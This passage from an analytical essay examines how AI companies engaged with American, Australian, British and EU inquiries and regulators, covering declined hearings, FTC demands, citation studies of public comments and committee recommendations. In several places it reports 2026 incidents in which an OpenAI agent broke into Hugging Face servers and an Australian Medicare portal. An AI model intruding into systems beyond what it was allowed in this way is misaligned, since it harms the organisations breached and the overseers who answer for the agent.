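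The American requests of 2026 followed that summer's agent incidents. On 3 August a House committee asked Altman for a briefing, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026). Briefings are usually private and unsworn. A week later House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, for public hearings with independent experts and with the chief executives under oath. As The Next Web pointed out, members of the minority cannot convene a hearing or issue a subpoena, so the decision was up to Johnson and the Republican chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive.

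The House does not seem to have acted on that request. A hearing on the incidents did follow in the Senate, where the Republican Josh Hawley chairs a subcommittee whose remit includes disaster management. Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Freking that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

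The subcommittee met on 30 September. Hawley said that Altman had been invited and had declined, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The senators heard from Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, who could explain how existing law might apply but not what OpenAI's staff had known in May. The subcommittee chose to meet a day before OpenAI's written answers were due. It could have questioned any witness more effectively after reading those answers.

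Whatever Altman's reason for not testifying was, a lawyer could have pointed to a pending lawsuit. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face intrusion, and anything Altman told the senators the next day might have been used in that case. Liu reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The lawsuit is a reasonable ground for caution, but large AI companies nearly always face some lawsuit, so a committee that always accepted this reason would rarely hear from them.

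In Australia, after the Medicare intrusion became public on 24 September, the Senate inquiry into AI and data centres wrote to Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October. OpenAI and Anthropic both declined, citing short notice, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). The invitations had arrived late the previous week. Anthropic asked for another date. OpenAI said it would stay in contact if the committee scheduled more hearings, and that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, would travel to Sydney for the Joint Select Committee's hearing on 6 October.

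A week gives a company little time to prepare its chief executive for questions about an incident it is still investigating, and the Senate's resolutions provide for reasonable notice. But Australian committees regularly hear witnesses by video, and OpenAI was able to publish its account of what it would do better for Australia on 28 September. Anthropic also had less to answer for, because the agent that got into the Medicare portal was OpenAI's.

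The Greens lead the Senate inquiry, and the governing Labor party leads the joint committee. Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, notes that the joint committee had not asked for either chief executive. Anthropic said it would send executives from the United States and Australia, but Stan does not name them or say which hearing they would attend.

### A regulator's order

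On the day of Hawley's hearing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The confirmation came one day after technology leaders signed an agreement on self-regulation at the White House. The FTC had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Ruberry (2026) called it the first major American regulatory action since the incidents (*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

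On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to compel top executives to testify about their products.

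A company that receives such an order from the FTC cannot decline because of a scheduling conflict and send a strategy officer to another agency instead. It can negotiate the scope and deadline, and it can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to compel it. This takes time, but a court order is a much more serious threat to the company than a senator's displeasure.

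The FTC can also demand existing documents, which may include messages that staff sent each other before anyone knew an investigation would follow, whereas a committee's invitation normally produces an account written or rehearsed for the occasion. The company still searches its own files, so it has some control over what it hands over, but it takes a legal risk if it leaves something out.

However, the FTC has to connect its questions to consumer protection, which mostly means unfair or deceptive business practices. This probably explains the interest in marketing, because a gap between what a company told customers about its safeguards and what its staff knew could be deceptive. It is less obvious how an intrusion into another firm's servers, or into an Australian government website, harmed OpenAI's customers. A parliamentary committee can ask about those intrusions without connecting them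 to consumer protection.

The public may also never see what the FTC collects. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas on 15 October and declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. American law keeps most material from such investigations confidential unless it comes out in a court case or a settlement. Congressional committees can get it from the FTC, but that again depends on the majority. The agency is not free of politics either. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a body that President Trump set up, as Curi notes. The order therefore has far more power over a company than a committee's letter, but outsiders have fewer ways to check what the FTC does with the results.

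### What a company gains by choosing

To a company, declining an invitation can look like ordinary scheduling. Between 3 August and 14 October 2026, legislators and officials in the United States and Australia alone sent OpenAI at least seven requests for information or testimony, most of them addressed to Altman. Accepting every one would take up much of a chief executive's time. A specialist may also give better answers than the chief executive, and committee members sometimes spend more of their time on speeches than on questions.

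Early testimony can also be wrong. A witness who testified before 28 September, when OpenAI corrected its statement about credentials, might have put the mistake on the parliamentary record in good faith.

In Australia, OpenAI ended up with the forum, witness and date that suited it, but its gain seems modest. The delay was five days. The joint committee's terms cover the risks of AI, so it was better suited to examining an agent that broke into a website than the Senate inquiry, which focuses on data centres, water and energy. Kwon was senior enough to commit the company, and did so when he said it would support mandatory incident reporting. But Australians lost the chance to ask Altman in public what he had known and when. They had some reason to want that chance, since the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, had already raised his "extreme concern" with Altman, The Straits Times reports.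 Stan quotes Sarah Hanson-Young, who chairs the Senate inquiry, as objecting that "This can’t all be done behind closed doors".

A company loses little by declining a hearing if it has a less public way to reach whoever will make the decision. Google and OpenAI missed the chance to influence two committees' letter on copyright, but they could still write at any length to the department drafting the policy. The Speaker who could have put Altman under oath had already met him. Microsoft, Google or a trade union with the same access would have the same advantage. A company without that access loses its say if it doesn't attend, so it should be keener to do so.

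How strongly a refusal suggests that a company is hiding something depends on how often companies refuse for mundane reasons, though critics sometimes treat a refusal as proof. Suppose a committee thinks it equally likely that a company does or does not have something to hide. If companies with something to hide decline 80 per cent of first invitations and the others decline 40 per cent, a refusal raises the probability of concealment from 50 to 67 per cent. Now suppose the committee had instead offered three dates, a video link and a choice of senior witnesses, and that 60 per cent of the companies with something to hide would decline those terms but only 10 per cent of the others would. A refusal would then raise the probability to 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general a committee learns more from a refusal when the invitation is more generous. A week's notice for a hearing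 in Canberra was not very generous, so the two companies' absence on 1 October is weak evidence about either of them.

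## What companies put in written submissions

A company that declines to appear at a hearing can still send the inquiry a written submission, which lets it give its account without being questioned as it does so. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough count of the evidence in such documents about AI. It covers comments that companies, other organisations and individuals sent to American federal agencies.

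### What 2,664 comments cited

A docket is an agency's file on a proposed rule or a request for information, including the comments it receives. The researchers selected 40 dockets about AI, from 10 agencies, that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. From the 13,698 comments in them, they dropped those shorter than two pages, near-copies from letter-writing campaigns, and every attachment after the first, which left 2,664. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other group. One of the main regressions lists only 26 dockets, and the paper does not explain the difference.

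Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then extracted the citations. To check its accuracy, the team marked up 101 comments by hand. About 82 per cent of the citing sentences the model extracted matched ones marked by hand, and it found about 90 per cent of the hand-marked sentences. For links and footnotes, both figures were close to 80 per cent. These errors would distort the comparison between groups only if the model extracted one group's citations less accurately than another's.

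The paper then used regressions to estimate how much each kind of commenter cites at a given length, adjusting for organisations that comment often and for dockets that attract more citations. The last column applies the resulting ratios to the paper's estimate for a typical business comment, about four citations.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of the same length | Implied citations in a comment of typical length |
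|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Longer comments also had more citations per page. By the paper's estimates, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business would have to write about twice as much as a university to cite as many sources.

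More than half of the 26,540 sources were websites, and businesses cited websites more than any other type of source. Universities cited research articles at 7.84 times the rate of businesses. One of the paper's charts gives 8.16, but the relevant coefficients in its regression table give 7.84 (e^(0.348 + 1.711)).

Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies writing fairly informal letters and their associations arguing from law and government documents. If so, counting only what companies file under their own names understates what the industry supplies. An official who wants to know what OpenAI or Google has told an agency should also read what their associations sent.

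### Companies citing themselves

Tran's team found that about 56 per cent of commenters cited their own work at least once, and no type of commenter differed reliably from the rest. *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* (Lauber, McGee and Gilmore, 2021), a study of food companies' submissions to the World Health Organization, had led the team to expect more self-citation from businesses than from others. The 38 commenters who cited themselves most, 5 per cent of the total, made 54.8 per cent of all self-citations. Thirteen of them were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions.

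The paper also reports that 41.9 per cent of citations to research were to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. This share did not differ reliably between groups. Of the preprints cited, 43.5 per cent later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Some of the others were probably too recent to have completed peer review.

Businesses stood out only when they cited their own research. Of those citations, 64.1 per cent were to preprints, compared with 48.6 per cent for civil society and 38.5 per cent for universities. The business figure (75 of 117 citations) is not adjusted for other factors, and the researchers offer it only as a lead for further study. It may mostly reflect AI researchers' habit of posting papers early, wherever they work. Still, when a company supports a claim to officials with its own study, that study will usually not have been peer reviewed.

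The paper's discussion describes businesses as the group that most often cites its own research, but the tables contradict this. They show that 15.6 per cent of the research businesses cited was their own, compared with 40.3 per cent for universities.

### What a count of citations misses

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies achieve information capture through comments alone. Companies' comments contain less technical material than other people's, whereas one would expect them to contain more if companies were overwhelming agencies with it. This is good evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which industry wins the written argument by citing more sources than everyone else.

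It is weaker evidence against Wagner's version, which is about volume. The regressions compare comments of equal length, so they don't capture differences in how much each group writes. The team also discarded extra attachments, where a company would put a long technical report. This was sensible, because they wanted only what commenters themselves cited, but an official has to deal with the attachments too.

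Company submissions can be long but cite little research. When the British government consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, four tobacco companies submitted 1,521 pages that cited 143 pieces of research, according to *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*. That is about one source for every 11 pages. A count adjusted for length would make these companies look like modest contributors, even though officials had to read all of those pages.

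Counting citations also misses evidence that companies supply directly. If a developer's comment included a table of unpublished test results, or the true cost of complying with a rule, the method would count no citations, though these are the facts an inquiry most needs from a company. A link to the company's own blog post would count as one. The low figures for business could therefore mean that companies assert things without support, or that they report what they know at first hand. The paper's method doesn't distinguish between the two, so officials should treat the ratio only as a reason to read the comments.

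Counting sources also doesn't show whether they support the claims attached to them. The plain-packaging study compared the submissions of two of the four companies, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International, with the research they cited. The companies had misquoted studies, demanded near-perfect methods from research they disliked, and left out relevant evidence of their own. A companion study, *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, describes a procedure that a committee's staff could copy to check whether cited work is independent. The researchers looked for a funding statement in the submission, then in the cited work, and then searched elsewhere for money passing between the work's author and a tobacco company.

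Other studies of tobacco and e-cigarette rules found a similar pattern to the AI figures. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation* found that industry submissions to New Zealand's consultation on e-cigarettes cited an average of 2.1 peer-reviewed sources each, compared with 9.6 for health organisations. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017), in *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, examined comments to the American drug regulator about flavoured e-cigarettes. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, opponents of regulation relied more than supporters on sources that were not peer-reviewed or had a conflict of interest. Both studies graded the sources as well as counting them, which nobody has yet done on this scale for AI.

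Tran's team also sorts commenters into roles that the political scientist Roger Pielke defined. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to a favoured policy, and an honest broker uses it to widen the choice. Because civil society organisations cite more of every kind of source than businesses do, the paper casts them as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates. But a campaign group can cite forty papers that all favour one policy, and the researchers acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses. The data do support the narrower claim that civil society organisations give officials more sources to look up.

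### Whether comments change the rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known study of which commenters influence agencies, analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence was greater when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments. Since businesses cite fewer sources than universities do, these results suggest that citations are not the main thing that persuades agencies.

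Those rules did not concern AI, and earlier studies had found little evidence that businesses had an advantage. Agencies may also have agreed with businesses for reasons that did not come from the comments. But the finding is consistent with the citation counts if companies persuade by other means, such as practical detail or the prospect of a lawsuit.

There is some evidence that written comments serve both to inform officials and to prepare for lawsuits. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) found that the American securities regulator responded more to high-quality comments from members of Congress than to comments from powerful members. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in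 which organised interests sent in massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later litigation. A court reviewing a rule will ask whether the agency dealt with the objections, so an objection can be worth filing even if the agency is sure to reject it.

In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. As Tran and colleagues report it, in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. A mention in the final document is therefore poor evidence of influence, and anyone tracing a company's effect on an AI rule has to compare the drafts.

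*When Will They Listen?* made such a comparison for 12 economically important rules and found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change policy much less often. Legal objections got the most detailed replies but rarely led to a change of policy, as Love's account would predict.

Written comments are also only the public part of the process. Before an important rule takes effect, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews it and meets interested groups. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, summarises a study by Haeder and Yackee which found that more lobbying of the office was associated with more extensive changes to rules, and that the process tended to favour business. A company with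 access to these meetings has less need to cite evidence in its written comments. Lobbying in the meetings can't be detected by studying the comments, so Tran and colleagues limit their conclusion to the comments.

### Two submissions from March 2025

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. It received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI and Anthropic each published theirs, so anyone can compare the two.

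| | OpenAI, 13 March | Anthropic, 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| Central claim | China could overtake the United States if American developers face too many restrictions | Systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Main requests | Federal law that overrides state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted works; faster building of infrastructure | Government testing for national-security risks; tighter controls on chip exports; 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 |
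| Claim about a Chinese rival | DeepSeek is subsidised and controlled by the state | DeepSeek's R1 model answered most questions about making biological weapons |
| Notable gap | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Copyright |

The most checkable figure in OpenAI's submission was its count of 781 AI-related bills before state legislatures that year. The count is a poor measure of the regulatory burden, because most state bills never become law and many of these would not have applied to a frontier developer. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in exchange for relief from state laws. Its copyright argument rested on a prediction that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones had no fair-use access. Nobody can check that prediction, and OpenAI had a direct interest in making it, because the New York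 Times and other publishers were suing the company over its training data.

The month before, OpenAI had published a safety report on its deep research product, warning that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The submission did not use this finding, though it was highly relevant to a national plan. This was not concealment, because the finding was already public, but an official who read only the submission would have learned much more about the dangers of regulation and of China than about the dangers of OpenAI's models.

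Anthropic warned in its submission that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, had shown worrying gains in tasks relevant to biological weapons, both in the company's internal tests and in exercises with the American and British AI institutes. Officials could have asked the institutes whether they agreed, which makes the claim stronger evidence than a bare assertion. But the warning also supported Anthropic's request for government testing and advertised how capable the model was, so it was not quite an admission against interest. It deserves some extra weight, though less than if it had hurt the company's case.

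Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but outsiders could check its claim about R1 by downloading the model and repeating the test. OpenAI's description of DeepSeek as state-controlled was harder to check, and it needed evidence because DeepSeek grew out of a privately owned hedge fund.

Anthropic's omission of copyright from its submission is as informative as what OpenAI wrote about it. Authors had sued Anthropic in August 2024, so the subject mattered to both companies. The omission may have an innocent explanation, such as a lawyer's advice to leave the matter to the courts. But Anthropic's later campaign in Australia showed that the submission was not a full list of what it wanted from governments. A submission also commits a company to very little unless someone later compares it with what the company does. Anthropic urged Washington to keep its capacity to test frontier models, for example,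 and 18 months later declined to give its latest model to the British institute.

Because OpenAI published its requests, other people could object. Tran and colleagues removed near-identical letters from their data, including some from an animation artist and a small business owner who protested against OpenAI and Google's demand for "special carve outs in copyright law". Removing these letters makes sense in a study of citations, since they cite nothing, but they were a different kind of evidence, from people whom the policy would affect.

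### OpenAI's paper on the European AI Act

No such reply was possible to a paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which places strict duties, such as human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. A public consultation on the proposal the year before had drawn 303 responses, of which 28 per cent came from businesses and 24 per cent from business associations, as Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, note. The seven-page paper from OpenAI came later and in private. It made four main requests:

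1. Keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk class if the provider bans high-risk uses, periodically assesses possible misuse and takes reasonable steps against it.
2. Drop a proposal to class systems as high-risk if their text could pass for a human's, and rely on duties to label AI content instead.
3. Let providers make safety changes without a new official assessment, unless they expect the change to do harm.
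4. Narrow the high-risk categories in education and employment, so that drafting a job description or an exam question would not count.

The argument for the first request is good. The draft would have denied the exemption to any provider with "sufficient reasons" to think that its system might be misused. OpenAI pointed out that this would reward providers for not checking for misuse risks. A drafter with no experience of running such a system could easily have missed that. OpenAI also supplied replacement wording, which officials could assess more easily than a general complaint. That wording described what OpenAI said it was already doing, and it didn't specify who would decide whether a provider's steps were reasonable.

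OpenAI proposed wording on employment that was narrower than its stated principle. It agreed that a system should count as high-risk if an employer relied on it as a primary input to a hiring decision, but its suggested text covered systems "intended to make decisions" about a person's suitability. A tool that ranked applicants and left the final choice to a manager would fall under the principle, but its maker could argue that it fell outside the text. A committee that accepts a company's drafting should check for gaps like this, intentional or not.

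OpenAI offered little evidence in its paper. Apart from drafts of the law, it cited only its own charter and a statement of best practice it had written with other developers. In Tran's study, both would probably count as self-citations. OpenAI wrote that it reviewed customers' applications and monitored for abuse, but it did not say how many applications it had refused or how much abuse it had found. It also stated that, with its safeguards, "GPT-3 or DALL·E output does not mislead people", but it offered no study to support this factual claim.

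Perrigo (2023) published the paper on 20 June 2023 in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, after freedom of information requests. Sam Altman had spent the previous month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation of AI. In London that May, he had said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the act, a warning he then withdrew. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but then refused to let those measures become a legal minimum.

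OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its submission, that it had commented on the draft as it then stood, and that it supported the goal of safe AI. It did not address the contrast with its public statements. The two positions do not directly contradict each other, since GPT-3 would presumably have fallen below the threshold in Altman's licensing proposal to the Senate. Leufer's complaint is also slightly unfair about the first request, which would have made assessing and reducing misuse a condition of the exemption. But someone who heard only the speeches would not have guessed that OpenAI had asked for lighter duties on the products it was selling.

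The European Parliament had approved its version of the act on 14 June, six days before the paper became public. That version no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out the clause on human-seeming text. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, and in October 2022 the American government argued that risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Parliament also added separate duties for foundation models, the large systems on which others build, and OpenAI says it supported that category. The paper may well have influenced the text, but nobody can say how much, because so many others made similar requests.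 If the officials who received the paper had published it at the time, critics could have responded to OpenAI's wording while the text could still be changed.

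## How committees in Australia and Britain used the companies' evidence

OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October 2026, and a regional head of policy to another in London a week later. Anthropic and Google were on both witness lists. Both committees reported in November on much the same subject, soon after the same incidents, so readers can compare what the companies wanted with what each committee recommended. An earlier British inquiry shows how easy it is to read too much into such a comparison.

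### The Lords inquiry into large language models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held its first hearing on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on 12 September 2023. The four witnesses were Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce (later the AI Security Institute); Jean Innes, who was about to take over the Alan Turing Institute, a national research body; Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge; and Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a British company known for releasing its models openly. One peer, asking about the next three years, told them that "you four know what you are talking about", which gave the company's policy chief the same standing as the professor.

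Lawrence told the Communications and Digital Committee that big technology companies wanted to keep their systems closed because they feared disruption, and that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" (transcript, *Large language models*, 2023). He added that worries about security and bad actors were also serious. Lawrence's chair at Cambridge is named after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but he told the committee that he was speaking independently, and his warning did not suit Google's interests.

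Brooks made a related point in which his company had a commercial interest. He said that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to develop, an "insurmountable barrier to entry", but that openly released models were now letting independent developers and small firms build on work that others had paid for. A committee that accepted this would probably view Stability AI's business model favourably.

The committee's February 2024 report found a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The committee feared that a few firms would consolidate their control unless the government gave priority to open competition and transparency. Stability AI got much of what it wanted, but that is little reason to think it had captured the committee. Lawrence, who had no product to sell, had said much the same, and peers could have reached that view by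 considering who could afford to train a large model.

OpenAI was less successful. It said in written evidence that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. The committee concluded that technology firms should not use people's work for commercial gain without permission or payment. It could have accepted OpenAI's claim and still reached this conclusion, because a company that needs copyrighted material can still pay for it.

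IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quotes the peers' recommendation for "enhanced governance measures" in the science department and regulators, to reduce the risk of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". Capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense is always intentional, so the peers seem to have meant the looser kind that Wei and colleagues describe, which can happen without intent. The peers' suggested remedies included bringing in outside critics to challenge policy and publishing proposed technical standards for comment.

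The committee thought the government had become too focused on catastrophic risks, but it also asked for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. In November 2026 Britain still had no law requiring them.

### Requests and recommendations in Australia

Anthropic asked Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence for more regulation, but also for policies that would help its own business. AAP reported on the day of the Sydney hearing that the company had warned in its submission that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the technical work needed to control models, and that "the industry needs to slow the pace at which AI capabilities improve". Anthropic called on governments, including Australia's, to impose safety obligations on AI companies. It also wanted Australia to adopt frontier models faster for defence and national security, and to create targeted copyright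 exemptions so that the company could train models there.

These requests are compatible if Anthropic wants frontier development to slow and existing AI to be adopted faster. The request to train in Australia is harder to reconcile with a slowdown, because training is how capabilities improve, though the company could reply that it will train its next model somewhere anyway. The warning about pace probably deserves more weight than the other points, since an interested party is more believable when it calls a risk serious than when it calls one small. Even so, a slowdown that binds everyone would disadvantage Anthropic much less than slowing down alone. The spread of AI-assisted attacks is a good argument for giving defenders advanced AI, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in this because it sells it.

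Google submitted that existing laws covered AI and that regulation should proceed sector by sector. It argued that Australia could become isolated from international standards, raise exporters' costs and wait longer for new technology if it made rules on its own. Microsoft and Google were expected to tell the committee that over-regulation would drive away investment and deprive the country of a productivity boom. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry also wanted standards in line with other countries', although many of its members buy AI rather than build it.

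OpenAI was in a weaker position, because the public had learned less than two weeks earlier that its agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal. Its witness, Jason Kwon, said the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. Outside the hearing, OpenAI, like Anthropic, was pressing the government to let it train on more Australian content.

On 13 October, the committee sent the Prime Minister early advice in an open letter, which The Queenslander described in *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Its final report, released on 24 November, made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

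| Request | Who made it | What the committee wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright exemptions for training | Anthropic | Payment for creators, with penalties for companies that don't comply | Rejected |
| Safety obligations on AI companies | Anthropic | An AI Safety Regulator | Adopted in outline |
| Reliance on existing laws, sector by sector | Google | An AI Safety Regulator | Rejected, at least for safety |
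| No separate Australian course on AI rules | Google | A course of its own, not simply that of bigger AI players | Mostly rejected |
| Rules that protect productivity gains | Google and Microsoft | Help for organisations, especially small ones, to get those gains | Aim shared |

The companies lost most clearly on copyright. Anthropic proposed exemptions resembling an opt-out model, under which developers may train on a work unless its owner objects. The early letter said that creators should be paid and keep control of their work, and the final report added a mechanism to make payment easier to enforce.

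The ABC rejected the companies' claim that licensing so much content was unfeasible, saying that it managed a high volume of copyright content on a far smaller budget. That is a fair point about effort, but a broadcaster clears particular works for particular uses, while a frontier developer wants a large part of everything ever published. A collective licence, in which one body collects fees for many owners, seems a better answer. The Copyright Agency had recently agreed one with Commonwealth Bank that lets the bank's workplace AI tools use news articles, research papers and book extracts. But that licence covers what the bank's tools can read, and training a frontier model would need a much larger one.

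Any penalty would also depend on the companies' own evidence. An author can't show that a developer trained on a novel without some record of the training data, and the developer holds the full record. If the government adopts the recommendation without requiring developers to disclose that record, the companies may pay little even if they lose the argument about payment.

The October hearing may not have changed anyone's mind about copyright. The earlier Senate committee on AI had already recommended in late 2024 that developers license and pay for the copyrighted works they use. The government's position has moved more. In October 2025 it ruled out an exception that would have let developers mine text and data without permission, but a year later AAP reported that it "has been considering" an opt-out model. That change is the most likely effect of the companies' campaign in Australia, if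 it had one, although the government may have had other reasons to reconsider. The committee's recommendations are now with the government.

On safety, the committee noted that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, had already raised the idea of a regulator when he announced mandatory AI safety and security protections on 10 November, two weeks before the committee reported. Anthropic had asked for safety obligations, but so had many others, and the government had little need for a company to suggest them because one of its websites had just been broken into.

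### Soft questions and a marked-up letter

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in the Guardian the day after the Sydney hearing that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh appeared as a witness two weeks later, Senator Jonathon Duniam, the deputy chair, demanded to know why he had not given the committee those questions.

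Duniam had a point, since an expert who knows what to ask helps more before a hearing than after it. But submissions had closed on 14 September, ten days before the public learned of the Medicare break-in, so Walsh could not have submitted questions about it in time. Preparing for a hearing is also the committee's job, and its staff could have called him. The problem could still be fixed when the two sides argued on 21 October, because Australian committees can send witnesses written questions after a hearing and this one had until 30 November to report.

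Persistent questioning can correct a false answer that would otherwise stand on the record. In September 2024 a Meta executive told the earlier Senate committee that the company had not used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train its AI. Senator David Shoebridge then put it to her that Meta had taken every public post since 2007 unless the user had set it to private, and she agreed. Members could have pressed Kwon in the same way about OpenAI's late email to Services Australia.

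Darcie Newland, of the Working with Women Alliance, criticised the hearing more broadly in The Point, a publication of the Australia Institute, a think tank. The article's headline raised the question of whether the hearing had been scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch". Newland wrote that parliamentarians had given the companies free rein to advertise, but was more troubled by the choice of subject. Newland argued that the wider debate focused on future systems that might escape human control, and that members had not asked about harms already happening, such as sexualised images made from ordinary photographs, synthetic child abuse material, and discrimination in hiring, housing and health care.

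This is the agenda-setting problem again, and readers of a transcript can see it only if they already know what is missing. It is less clear that the companies caused it. OpenAI would hardly have chosen to talk about agents escaping control two weeks after Australians learned that one of its own agents had done so, and by then such escapes were no longer only a prediction. The final report also covered more than the hearing Newland described. For example, it recommends that the government encourage employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools.

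The Greens alleged capture. They had a grievance, because OpenAI and Anthropic had declined an invitation from the separate Senate inquiry the party leads, but the charge could still be right. It looks weak on the Carpenter and Moss test because the committee's recommendations went against the companies on copyright, where they had a great deal to gain. The charge would be easier to sustain against the government if it later adopted an opt-out model.

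Senator David Pocock, an independent, complained about political rather than corporate influence. He said the prime minister's office had checked the committee's early letter before it went out. AAP saw the marked-up copy, in which a senior adviser made several suggestions and wrote "fine" beside some passages. Pocock said the recommendations had been "pre-vetted", that the chair had no time to consider changes, and that he was increasingly worried the committee was "being used to serve a political purpose". The chair, Jo Briskey of the governing Labor party, and Duniam, who is in the opposition, both insisted that the committee was working independently.

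Duniam's support is some evidence in Briskey's favour, because an opposition senator has little reason to help the prime minister's office write its own advice. The committee had also reached consensus on the letter, though not all members agreed with the overall approach. But the letter was supposed to tell the prime minister what the committee thought, and it is less useful to him if his own staff edited it first. Publishing the drafts would show whether the adviser changed anything important.

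Nobody has suggested that a company was involved in this episode, but a company that failed to persuade the committee could in principle take its case to the adviser. The published evidence would not show any change it secured that way. It seems that this did not happen here, or did not work, because the letter as sent contained copyright advice that the companies opposed.

### The London session

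Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee arranged its witnesses differently. Its programme for 13 October, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists three panels.

| Start | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2 pm | Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, all AI researchers |
| 3 pm | Lord Booth-Smith (Anthropic), Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind) and Rob Sherman (Meta) |
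| 4 pm | Henry de Zoete (AI Security Institute), Cat Little (Cabinet Office) and Alexandra Jones (the business and science department) |

All four companies appeared. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), published the next day, confirms this and adds that members immediately put the evidence of former OpenAI and Anthropic employees to the companies' representatives. Walsh's hard questions came a day too late to be used in Sydney, but in London the first panel could supply such questions an hour before the companies gave evidence.

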